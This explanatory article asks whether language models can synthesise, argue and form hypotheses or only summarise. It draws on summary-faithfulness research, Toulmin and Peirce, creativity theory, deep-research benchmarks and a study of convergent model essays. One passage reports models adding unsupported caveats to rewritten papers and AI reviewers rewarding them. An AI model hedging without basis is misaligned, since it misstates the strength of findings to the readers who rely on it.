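# Whether language models can produce original analysis and persuasive argument, or only summarise evidence

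## What separates a summary, an argument and a hypothesis

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to condense long documents, answer questions, draft essays and help with research. Few people doubt that the models summarise fluently. The dispute is over whether they can also form a claim that their sources do not contain, defend it against objections, and propose an explanation that turns out to be right. King (2026), who led the work on Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, assesses the models in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. He considers breadth their main strength, since they can connect distant fields of research. In his view, their main weakness is that how plausible a sentence sounds is only weakly related to whether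 it is true.

Summarising, arguing and explaining are different tasks, and a writer can be good at one and poor at another. An argument can persuade readers even if it is wrong.

### One example in four forms

In an invented example, a city council wants to know how bus lanes affect its streets, and it has three studies. The first found that bus journeys became shorter after a lane opened. The second found that shop takings on Mill Street fell after a lane opened there. The third found that takings rose after a lane opened on Castle Street, where the council had also moved the parking spaces round the corner. A writer could do four things with this material.

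| Form | What the writer produces | What it adds to the studies | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "The first study found shorter bus journeys. The second found lower takings on Mill Street. The third found higher takings on Castle Street, where the council moved the parking." | Brevity | It misreports a study |
| Synthesis | "Trade did not respond to bus lanes in one direction: takings rose on the street where parking moved and fell on the other." | A pattern across the studies | It misses the pattern, or reports one that is not there |
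| Argument | "The council should move parking round the corner before it opens another lane on a shopping street." | A claim, with reasons to accept it | The reasons do not carry the reader from the evidence to the claim |
| Hypothesis | "Takings fall when shoppers lose nearby parking; the bus lane itself makes no difference." | An explanation that reaches beyond the evidence | Its predictions turn out false |

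The synthesis is the first sentence here that doesn't appear in any of the studies. Each study of takings covered a single street, so neither could compare the two streets. But anyone who accepts the findings has to accept the synthesis. The same isn't true of the argument, because a reader can believe every number in all three studies and still reject the claim about parking.

### Staying faithful and finding the pattern

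A summary is judged by its faithfulness to the source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines this through entailment. The source supports a sentence in the summary if the sentence must be true whenever the source is true, and contradicts it if the sentence must be false whenever the source is true. With the three studies as the source, "Takings fell on Castle Street" would be a contradiction. Many bad sentences are neither supported nor contradicted. "Shopkeepers on Mill Street opposed the lane" conflicts with nothing in the studies, but neither they nor outside knowledge support it, so the paper would class it as fabricated.

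Some summary sentences follow from the source only with the help of outside knowledge, and Ding and colleagues give these a category of their own. In one of their examples, a news story reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary is true, but only a reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket can tell that the story supports it. Whether to count such sentences as errors depends on what the summary is for.

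Synthesis goes further than summary. *Summarizing study characteristics and preparing for synthesis* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical evidence, describes it as combining data from several studies to reach conclusions about the evidence as a whole. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) makes this testable. A synopsis of film reviews should match their balance of opinion and change when that balance changes, so removing most of the hostile reviews should make the synopsis more positive. Formally, the paper treats the right answer as a weighted average of the verdicts in the sources.

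An average alone would mislead the council. If the fall on Mill Street counts as −1 and the rise on Castle Street as +1, the mean is 0, which suggests that bus lanes do not affect trade and hides the one known difference between the streets. DeYoung and colleagues want a synopsis of mixed reviews to convey that the critics disagreed, but a good synthesis should also identify what divides the sources and weigh them. King points out that several papers analysing the same data are not independent evidence. A fourth report that reanalysed the Mill Street receipts, for example, would give the council no more evidence about other streets.

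### The parts of an argument

The usual terms for the parts of an argument come from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains them with Toulmin's own example. Someone makes the claim that a man named Harry is a British subject. The grounds, which Toulmin called "data", are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule connecting the grounds to the claim, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier, "presumably". Both of Harry's parents might be foreigners, or he might have become an American, and these exceptions make up the rebuttal. If someone doubts the warrant, the speaker can cite the nationality statutes, which Toulmin called its backing.

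The council's argument can be broken down in the same way. Its claim is that parking should move first, and its grounds are the takings on the two streets. It needs two warrants. The first, about cause, is that what happened on Mill Street and Castle Street will generally happen on similar streets. That warrant is weak because it rests on only two streets. The second, about values, is that a council ought to protect its shops' trade when it can do so cheaply, which no study of takings could establish. A councillor who puts bus passengers first could take the same three studies and conclude that the city should build lanes everywhere without waiting for new parking.

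A fair version would add a qualifier and a rebuttal: the council should *probably* move the parking first, unless takings on Castle Street rose for some other reason, such as a popular new shop. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, an encyclopedia entry from a French language-research laboratory, links the two, so that "probably" should reflect a specific objection the speaker has taken into account. On this view, a "probably" with no stated exception only softens the claim, and a writer can use many of them without considering any objections.

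The standard for a good warrant varies by field. Toulmin compared three warrants, which let a speaker infer that a whale is a mammal, that someone from Bermuda is British, and that someone from Saudi Arabia is Muslim. They look alike, but Verheij explains that the first rests on a system of classification, the second on law and the third on statistics. So nobody can judge every argument by its form alone. Mathematics is unusual because a sound proof leaves no room for exceptions.

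### From a surprise to an explanation

King defines a scientific hypothesis as a proposed addition or revision to scientific knowledge that explains observations, predicts new ones or identifies a previously unrecognised regularity. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the reasoning that produces such proposals abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out his scheme in three steps. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would not be surprising. So there is some reason to suspect that A is true.

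The council is surprised that trade fell on one street and rose on another, although both got a bus lane. If Mill Street lost its parking when the lane opened, and shoppers stay away when they cannot park, the difference is what one would expect. This hypothesis goes beyond the evidence, since the second study contains nothing about parking, but it can be checked. It also predicts that takings will hold steady on a street that gains a lane and keeps all its parking. A prediction that an expected effect will be absent is a null hypothesis in the sense used here. If takings fall on that street anyway, that is evidence against the explanation.

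King gives the logical form as Theory ∧ Hypothesis ⊨ Observation, which means that what is already known, together with the hypothesis, entails what people saw. The weakness of abduction is that many hypotheses can fit this form for the same observation. A supermarket opening near Mill Street would explain the lower takings equally well. To choose among rival hypotheses, a researcher has to ask how likely each was beforehand, how much it explains, how simple it is, and which observation would tell them apart.

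In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a deeper problem with Peirce's claim that abduction is the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas. The hypothesis, A, already appears in the second step of Peirce's scheme, so whoever reasons this way must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt considered reading abduction as a filter that picks out ideas worth testing, but rejected that too, because endlessly many hypotheses could account for any given fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that perhaps only a handful of them would explain the fact satisfactorily. Most philosophers now use "abduction" for the later stage of judging which of the available explanations is best. Having an idea is a separate ability from recognising a good one, so a test of one is not necessarily a test of the other.

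One famous hypothesis was close to a synthesis of existing evidence. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, to thicker blood and clumping platelets, while others reported that fish oil reduced both. No publication had connected the two findings. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help patients with the syndrome. The links were already in print, but his conclusion did not follow from them, and as King stresses, only experiments could show whether it was correct.

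### New to whom, and new in what way

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are both novel and valuable. She observes that a computer can combine stored concepts indefinitely, but that producing combinations worth having is difficult.

An idea can be new in two senses. It is psychologically creative, or P-creative, when it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, when nobody has had it before. A student who works out the parking hypothesis unaided has been P-creative, even if transport planners had the idea decades ago. The distinction is hard to apply to language models because they are trained on so much text that an apparently new idea may come from their training material. King therefore wants evaluators to compare a machine's hypothesis with both the published literature and whatever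 they can see of that material. He argues that the strongest test uses a problem nobody has yet solved.

Boden also separates three ways of reaching a new idea. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploring means working within an accepted style of thought, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, and finding what its rules allow. She writes that most professional artists and scientists, including the most celebrated, spend most of their time exploring. Transforming means changing one of the rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene, until August Kekulé dropped the assumption and opened up a new area of chemistry. Boden admits that the boundary between exploring and transforming is blurred, since even a small rule change permits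 something previously impossible, and somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental.

### How developers train a language model

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model makes predictions about a very large collection of text. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as taking weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns a great deal about language and the world, but nothing in this procedure requires its sentences to be true.

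Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalise others. Some rewards are based on which answers people prefer. Others, common in mathematics and programming, are based on whether an answer passes a check. This difference matters for original work because a machine can check a proof or run a program, but no automatic check can settle whether a council should move its parking.

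A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, in which it can break a task into parts and compare possible answers. This takes more computing power with every use. The clearest gains have come in fields such as mathematics, where each step can be checked.

### How researchers score ideas and arguments

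Measuring originality usually means comparing more texts than people can read side by side, and one shortcut is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. If two lists are treated as arrows u and v, their cosine similarity is u·v / (|u||v|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* to look for unusual claims in essays. They had a language model split each essay into parts adapted from Toulmin's scheme, turned each part into a list of 768 numbers, and counted a claim as rare when even its nearest neighbours were far away.

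This kind of distance is a rough guide. A similarity score may place "Protein A activates protein B" close to "Protein A does not activate protein B" because they share nearly all their words. King uses such pairs to show how similar sentences can make very different scientific claims. The score also cannot distinguish a rare insight from a rare mistake.

Another shortcut is the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a complete set of instructions for one. The judge receives a source document and a single sentence from a summary. It must answer 1 if the source directly supports every factual claim in the sentence, and 0 if it doesn't or if the judge is in doubt. A judge that followed these instructions would have to give the parking hypothesis a 0. That is the correct score for faithfulness to the source, but it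 is useless for judging the hypothesis itself.

Language models used as judges also have biases. Inoshita and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Bevilacqua and colleagues that essay scorers built on language models tend to rate AI-written texts above human ones. Ding and colleagues used five models only to check sentences that people had already labelled. The human annotators reviewed a sentence whenever any model's label differed from theirs.

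Raters often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to give either one a mark. Pairwise comparison collects many such choices, from people or from LLM judges, and the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts them into a ranking. Each text gets a positive number called its strength. If text A has strength a and text B has strength b, then

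P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

If A has a strength of 2 and B has a strength of 1, A wins with probability 2 / (2 + 1), or two times in three. The analyst estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 20 and 10 would give the same odds. The model places every text on a single scale of quality, so it fits the data poorly when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The strengths also measure a text only against the others in the pool, so a poor hypothesis can rank first if the rest are poor too.

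## How well models summarise sources and draw conclusions from them

Models rarely write summaries that contradict the source, which is the simplest fault to check for. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built on scientific papers, checked summaries of different lengths from five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For every model, more than 89% of the output followed from the source, 0.4% or less contradicted it, and the remaining tenth or so did neither.

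*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the common view that models have largely solved summarising. That view is based on findings that both people and LLM judges prefer model summaries to human ones, and that model summaries contain fewer hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source). The paper argues that LLM judges can favour a text because of the order in which the texts are shown or because it resembles their own writing. It also argues against counting all outside information as hallucination, because people more often add it on purpose to give context, while models more often make it up.

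### Conclusions broader than the source

A clinical trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, the model LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence omits the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, but it would probably pass a check for contradictions.

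In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three changes: turning a finding about a study's participants into a statement about a whole category of people, moving a result from the past tense into the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already drew a broad conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarise the abstracts, the number of summaries that did so rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3, but only to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. DeepSeek's number rose to 87, ChatGPT-4o's to 80 and LLaMA's to 93, while Claude's fell to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, much as telling people not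 to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they have not tested this. Setting the models to produce less random text helped.

The researchers compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the expert summaries. However, the experts write for other doctors, and a university press office might have drawn broader conclusions than they did.

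The test is also strict. It counts a change from "coffee did not cause extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not cause extra heartbeats" as an error, even if the evidence supports the general claim. That is reasonable if the user asked only for a summary, but the counts therefore measure departures from the source, not false statements.

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret generic sentences. These sentences, such as "parental warmth is protective", describe a category without specifying how many of its members they apply to. The paper raises the possibility that models overuse generics because they treat them as too credible. It did not repeat the summarising test on newer models, so the 2025 rates may no longer hold.

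Newer models can instead be too cautious. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) found that models rewriting research papers added caveats with no basis in the originals. Deleting only those caveats from 144 rewrites by four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, removed about a fifth of the words. AI reviewers then scored the shorter versions 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale. A developer who trained a model on such scores would be rewarding it for adding unsupported caveats.

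How much a summary should hedge depends on the source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly journal articles state their findings. The model rated claims as strongest in the formal sciences, such as mathematics, and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Summarising every source confidently would therefore overstate findings most in the humanities and social sciences.

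### From restating a paper to judging it

*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Sheng, 2025) tested Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5, now several generations old, on four tasks, each requiring more judgement than the last. All four used the same 246 articles from three leading journals in information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. The models received only each article's introduction and conclusion.

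The first task, reproduction, was to write keywords and an abstract. A panel of 87 people, nearly all graduate students, compared the generated abstracts with the published ones and gave the generated ones an average reliability rating of 3.3 out of 5, which the researchers call acceptable.

For comparison, the researchers asked Gemini to pick the better of two articles. They asked about every pair twice, swapping the order, and its choice often changed. They then counted each article's wins minus its losses and compared the resulting ranking with the evenly spaced one that an error-free judge would produce. If each choice is wrong with probability ε, the two choices for a pair will differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The best fit put ε between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the type of article; an ε of 0.5 would mean guessing. This estimate is based on Gemini's inconsistency, because nobody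 independently established which article in each pair was better.

When Gemini scored articles one at a time from 1 to 10, its scores averaged 8.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Some clustering is to be expected, because every article had already passed review at a leading journal. But scores this close together would be little use to an editor choosing among articles.

In the last task, reflection, Gemini produced 3,690 criticisms. The most frequent were "lack of empirical evidence", "limited generalizability" and "limited scope of analysis". Gemini had not seen the sections where the articles present their evidence, so the test itself may have caused the first criticism. The panel rated the criticisms 3.1 out of 5 for insight, significantly below the 3.3 for abstracts, but the gap is small and the two ratings measure different things. The study's clearest evidence of a drop comes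 from the comparing and scoring tasks, where Gemini had to give a verdict.

More recent models have done better at some kinds of judgement. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models on research into microbes and cancer. The models' ratings of the strength of the evidence were close to the experts'. The models caught only one of the four errors that human evaluators had found in how the papers presented their results, but GPT-5 also found three that the evaluators had missed. When asked for a study's limitations, the models tended to repeat one another, while the experts generally raised different, complementary points. Consulting several models may therefore add less than consulting several experts.

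### How benchmarks score a research report

A deep research agent is a language model that searches for sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. It can only draw conclusions from the sources it finds, and finding them all is hard. *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes a test in which René Bekkers of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam asked fifteen AI literature-search tools to find 48 known replications of studies on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third, and all fifteen together found half.

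Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure only coverage in *DRBench Pro*. They start from a Wikipedia article, follow its links for up to three steps, and write a hidden yes-or-no criterion for each connection, about 300 per question. Breadth is how evenly a report covers the main branches of the topic, and depth is how far it follows chains of connected facts. Of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5 did best, with 53% for breadth, 62% for depth and 57% overall. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43% for breadth, 54% for depth and 48% overall. Depth scores are higher partly because the formula gives extra weight to the branches a report covers best. Even depth measures only coverage of known facts, so an agent could score full marks without drawing any conclusion of its own.

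Other benchmarks try to score the conclusions too. *DeepResearch Bench* sets 100 tasks at doctoral level and uses one method for the quality of the report and another for its citations. For quality, an LLM judge marks the report and a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The published score is

100 × (report's mark) / (report's mark + reference's mark),

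so 50 means a tie. The reference reports came from Google's Gemini research agent in April 2025. For citations, a program pairs each statement with the web page it cites and checks whether the page supports it. A statement can pass this check and still be false, if the page is wrong.

Good citations and good analysis do not always go together. In results that *InfiAgent* (2026) collected for older systems, Perplexity's research agent had the highest citation accuracy, 83%, but scored 36 for insight. A search agent built on GPT-5 scored 51 for insight, but only 33% of its citations were accurate.

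"Insight" is loosely defined. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the "quality of analysis and insight generation", which leaves much to the judge's interpretation. In *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) use narrower criteria. They drew 9,430 yes-or-no items from 132 articles by experts and divided them into information recall, analysis and presentation. Each item covers a single fact or inference. In January 2026, even the strongest systems met fewer than half of them.

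*ResearchRubrics* grades agents' responses to realistic requests against more than 2,500 criteria written by experts. The leading agents in its original test met under 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed unstated context and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved.

For the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan tested newer agents on all three benchmarks and on a test of its own. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude on Opus 5 and Gemini on 3.7 Flash.

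| Benchmark | What it scores | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Comprehensiveness | 55.4 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
| | Insight | 55.8 | 53.9 | 50.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Information recall | 42.0 | 44.4 | 41.8 |
| | Analysis | 52.3 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| ResearchRubrics | Explicit requirements | 83.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| | Synthesis | 69.1 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| | Citation quality | 64.4 | 67.3 | 32.7 |
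| Meituan's own test | Content | 87.1 | 80.8 | 71.7 |
| | Analysis | 66.6 | 44.1 | 18.6 |

Whether insight lags behind coverage depends on the benchmark. On ResearchRubrics, scores for synthesis are 9 to 16 points lower than scores for explicit requirements, and the gap is far wider on Meituan's own test, which the company scored with an automatic evaluator. On DeepResearch Bench II, all three agents do better at analysis than at recall, as does Meituan's own agent, LongCat, which scores 60.7 for analysis and 46.4 for recall. On DeepResearch Bench, the scores for insight and coverage are nearly equal, but each compares an agent with the 2025 reference on that quality alone, so they don't show whether the agent's insight is as good as its coverage.

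These results do not show that agents are generally good at finding facts and bad at analysing them. They are also weak evidence about originality, because each analysis item on DeepResearch Bench II is based on a conclusion in the expert's article. A report earns credit for reaching that conclusion, but none for a sound one that the expert did not draw.

### Theorizer: from papers to theories

Theorizer, a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), reads papers in order to propose general laws. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, describe its steps:

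1. A user enters a topic, such as language models with an added memory. The system looks for up to 100 relevant papers, and searches their references if it finds too few.
2. It designs a form for the facts that a theory of the topic would need, such as the kind of memory and the results with and without it.
3. An inexpensive model fills in one form for each paper.
4. A stronger model reads the forms and proposes theories. Each contains one or more laws, with the conditions under which the law should hold and the evidence for it.
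5. The model reviews and revises each theory.

The team used GPT-4.1 to generate 2,856 theories on 100 topics in AI and language processing. In some runs they gave the model the papers, and in others it relied on what it had learned in training. They instructed it to aim for either accuracy or novelty.

The team tested the laws against papers from the second half of 2025, which the system had not used. A language model turned each law into about five predictions and specified what experiment would count as a test of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each paper supported a prediction, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. A prediction's precision is the number of supporting papers divided by the number that support or contradict it, so nine supporting and one contradicting give 0.9.

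| Instructions | Model relied on | Average precision | Laws that any later paper tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Training alone | 0.88 | 45% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 0.90 | 51% |
| Novelty | Training alone | 0.34 | 4% |
| Novelty | Papers | 0.61 | 16% |

Reading the papers made almost no difference to precision when the model aimed for accuracy. The high score probably owes much to safe predictions, since researchers often leave negative results unpublished and few papers therefore contradict a forecast that a popular technique will help. Reading the papers made a much larger difference when the model aimed for novelty, although the 0.34 is based on only 34 laws and the 0.61 on 121. Part of the benefit may also have come from newer information, since GPT-4.1's training knowledge ended in June 2024 and the papers ran to June 2025. GPT-4.1 was also overconfident about its novel laws,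 giving them a 67% to 76% chance of being true.

The team had other models judge whether a sample of the laws was new compared with the 70 or so papers retrieved for each topic, so the laws may have been proposed elsewhere. Among the accuracy-focused laws that drew on papers, 82% extended the scope of a known relationship and 36% proposed a new effect. Peters and Chin-Yee count extending a finding's scope as an error in a summary, but it is legitimate in a theory, where the law states its conditions and later experiments can test it.

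Theorizer also began to repeat ideas when the team entered the same topic several times. It soon produced only duplicates when run without papers, but repeated ideas less often when given them.

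## How models build an argument on a contested question

Repetition like Theorizer's matters for a different reason on a contested question, such as whether restaurants should put salt on the table. No experiment will settle the question, and readers learn from the range of arguments that different people make. A model could write a sensible essay and add nothing to the debate, because every other model writes the same one.

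In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same questions to see how often models from different companies return to the same few plausible arguments. The title is their term for this kind of convergence.

### Comparing people and models on the same debates

The human essays came from two publications that invited several writers to answer the same question. The researchers took 1,039 essays, with a median length of 352 words, from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ran until 2018. They took another 448, with a median of 1,150 words, from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. They left out questions whose answers would change within about a year, because the models know about later events.

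Five models wrote 23,381 essays on these questions: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study appeared in June 2026, so it predates the strongest current models. The models wrote under three conditions:

- **Question only.** The model received the debate question and wrote one essay at a time, without seeing its other attempts.
- **Request for diversity.** The model wrote a whole set of essays in one response, as many as there were human writers. The instructions told it to vary the position, the claims, the supporting arguments and their order as much as possible.
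- **Human position supplied.** The model received one writer's main argument, tone and anonymised background, and wrote the essay as that person might have.

Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, then reduced each essay to a one-sentence main argument and a list of supporting arguments. It compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. For example, an argument for reducing traffic on a main street by adding bus and bicycle lanes overlaps only weakly with one for reducing it by raising parking prices, because they share an aim but not a proposal.

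Simply counting the arguments without a match would favour small groups, where each argument has fewer others to match. The researchers therefore calculated a unique rate, the share of arguments that would have no match in a random sample of a fixed size, m. If a group G contains |G| arguments, and argument i matches dᵢ of the others, the rate is

Uₘ(G) = (1 / |G|) × Σᵢ [ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1) ],

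where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The part in square brackets is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches.

Suppose two of five essays share an argument, the other three match no other essay, and the sample size is 3. Each unmatched essay contributes 1. A sample that contains one of the matching essays also includes two of the other four. Three of the six possible pairs leave out its match, so each matching essay contributes 3/6, or 0.5. The unique rate is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8. With all five essays in the sample, it would fall to 0.6.

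### Five models, one answer

With only the question to go on, the models repeated one another far more than the people did.

| Measure | People | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Unique supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |
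| Essays with a strong stance, two-sided *New York Times* debates | 76.1% | 63.4% |

The 3.4% figure shows how often the models' usual answers coincide. For each debate, the researchers picked each model's most typical argument and compared those five, leaving out any unusual essays a model wrote. They counted each human writer's argument as it stood, so the procedure probably widens the gap between the models and the human writers.

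One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models gave the same representative answer, that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop neurotically pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers also argued this. Another wanted more emphasis on hand washing, and another traced the obsession to nineteenth-century society and to advertising that plays on social anxiety. One argued that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures. Others wrote about religious purification as a search for the sacred, and about how futile it is to try to control the mess of suburban life.

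The models' answer is reasonable. Across the *New York Times* debates, 77% of their representative arguments matched something that at least one person had written, but the models left out most of the other arguments people made.

The models' essays also took weaker positions. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, a model judged which side each essay took and how strongly. Neither side was taken in 9.4% of the models' essays and 7.2% of the human ones, so the main difference was in strength. A typical model essay chose a side and then qualified it. ICAR's account of Toulmin implies that qualifying a claim is good practice if the writer has a specific exception in mind, but the labels don't show whether the models' qualifications reflected specific exceptions. The labels are also rough, since the one researcher who checked them agreed with 14 out of 20.

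### Supporting arguments and the order of an essay

Two people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. To test whether models also do this, the researchers chose 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. The figures of 41.0% and 9.1% for supporting arguments come from these debates.

Kim and colleagues found that models' arguments tended to rely on abstract principles, unnamed "research", and proposals that balanced several interests. People more often named a particular case or remedy. In a debate about cybersecurity, for example, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software patches, while MiniMax's argument relied on the principle that the damage from a breach extends far beyond the company responsible.

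The same general point can often support either side. In 26 two-sided debates, model essays on opposite sides shared an average of 12.7% of their supporting arguments, compared with 6.5% for essays written by people. One model essay argued for allowing doping in sport because drug testing favours wealthy athletes, who can afford to evade it. Another argued against allowing it because wealthy nations would have better drugs. Both arguments rest on the advantage of wealth, and neither is unreasonable, but working out which policy would reduce that advantage requires more specific evidence than either essay offers.

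Giving the models a person's position helped only a little. When one model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, less than half the rate for the people themselves. When all five models wrote on behalf of the same person, the rate was 6.8%. A brief description of someone's job, tone and conclusion evidently leaves out much of what that person would use to defend the conclusion.

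The essays were also similar in structure. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the role of every paragraph, such as thesis, support, concession or proposal. In the *New York Times* debates, human writers followed one supporting paragraph with another 50.5% of the time and moved on to a proposal 12.3% of the time. For models given only the question, the figures were 36.0% and 29.4%. The models were more likely to open with their claim, support it briefly and end with a recommendation. Human writers spent longer on their reasons and included more explanation and the occasional story.

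Some of this may come from the instructions to engage directly with the issue and ground the essay in evidence and reasoning, which left little room for anecdotes. The labels for paragraph roles are also the least reliable in the study. Two researchers who labelled 83 paragraphs gave the same full set of roles to only 54% of them, and the model matched their agreed answers 51% of the time.

### When models are asked for variety

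Models can produce a wider range of arguments when asked. When models were asked for diversity, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique within its own set, above the comparable human rate of 62%. The rate was 63% for DeepSeek, 58% for Claude, 53% for MiniMax and 45% for GPT. A single answer to a plain question therefore doesn't show the full range of arguments a model could make.

The comparison favours the models in one way, because a model that writes all its essays in one response can avoid repeating its earlier arguments, while contributors to a newspaper debate write separately. Gemini's 82% shows that it can deliberately vary its arguments, which is useful for brainstorming, but it doesn't show how much the essays would differ if five people each asked for one.

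The models' range of arguments also overlapped only partly with people's. Each model produced between 50% and 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made in the *New York Times* debates, and all five together produced 73.9%. Together they produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models produced the argument about hand washing, but only one produced the argument about religious purification.

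In the other direction, between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments matched nothing that any human writer in the debate had said. The study did not rate whether these arguments were good or even relevant, so the figure alone cannot show whether they were original or merely off the point. The published examples suggest several different things:

- In the debate about salt shakers, three of the five models argued that restaurants should remove them to reduce people's sodium intake. None of the six human writers did. The argument is relevant, but it is standard health advice, so it was new only to that debate.
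- Asked whether veganism is good for everyone, all five models argued that it cannot be until plant-based food is affordable and accessible to all. No human writer did. Here the models left the human range and converged again outside it.
- On cleanliness, one model argued that Americans are not too obsessed at all, but dangerously inconsistent between private and public places. This answers the question directly and rejects its premise. Of these examples, it has the best claim to originality.

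No one could call even that last argument historically creative, in Boden's sense, without searching far beyond nine newspaper essays. Each debate had about five writers, and another five would have made other arguments, some of which might have matched the models'.

The choice of writers also affects the human figures. Editors who commission several answers to one question have good reason to invite people who disagree and to avoid repetition, so the invited writers probably overlap less than five people picked at random would. They are a fair comparison for an editor considering replacing contributors with models, but a less fair one for judging how models compare with the general public.

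Another worry is that a model decided which arguments matched. On 100 pairs of main arguments, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with each of two researchers 93% of the time about whether they matched, and the researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. That is good agreement, but reducing an essay to one sentence may remove what made it distinctive. The results also depend heavily on how a match is defined. If only equivalent arguments count, 94.9% of people's supporting arguments are unique, compared with 60.6% of the models'. The models look far less repetitive under this definition, but the gap is still more than 30 percentage points.

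The models might also have remembered old debates from their training, so Kim and colleagues checked six *Boston Review* forums published between May 2025 and February 2026. All six appeared after Gemini's training data ended, and at least one appeared after GPT's and Claude's did. The pattern was the same in these forums, where 84.0% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

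### What automatic evaluators prefer

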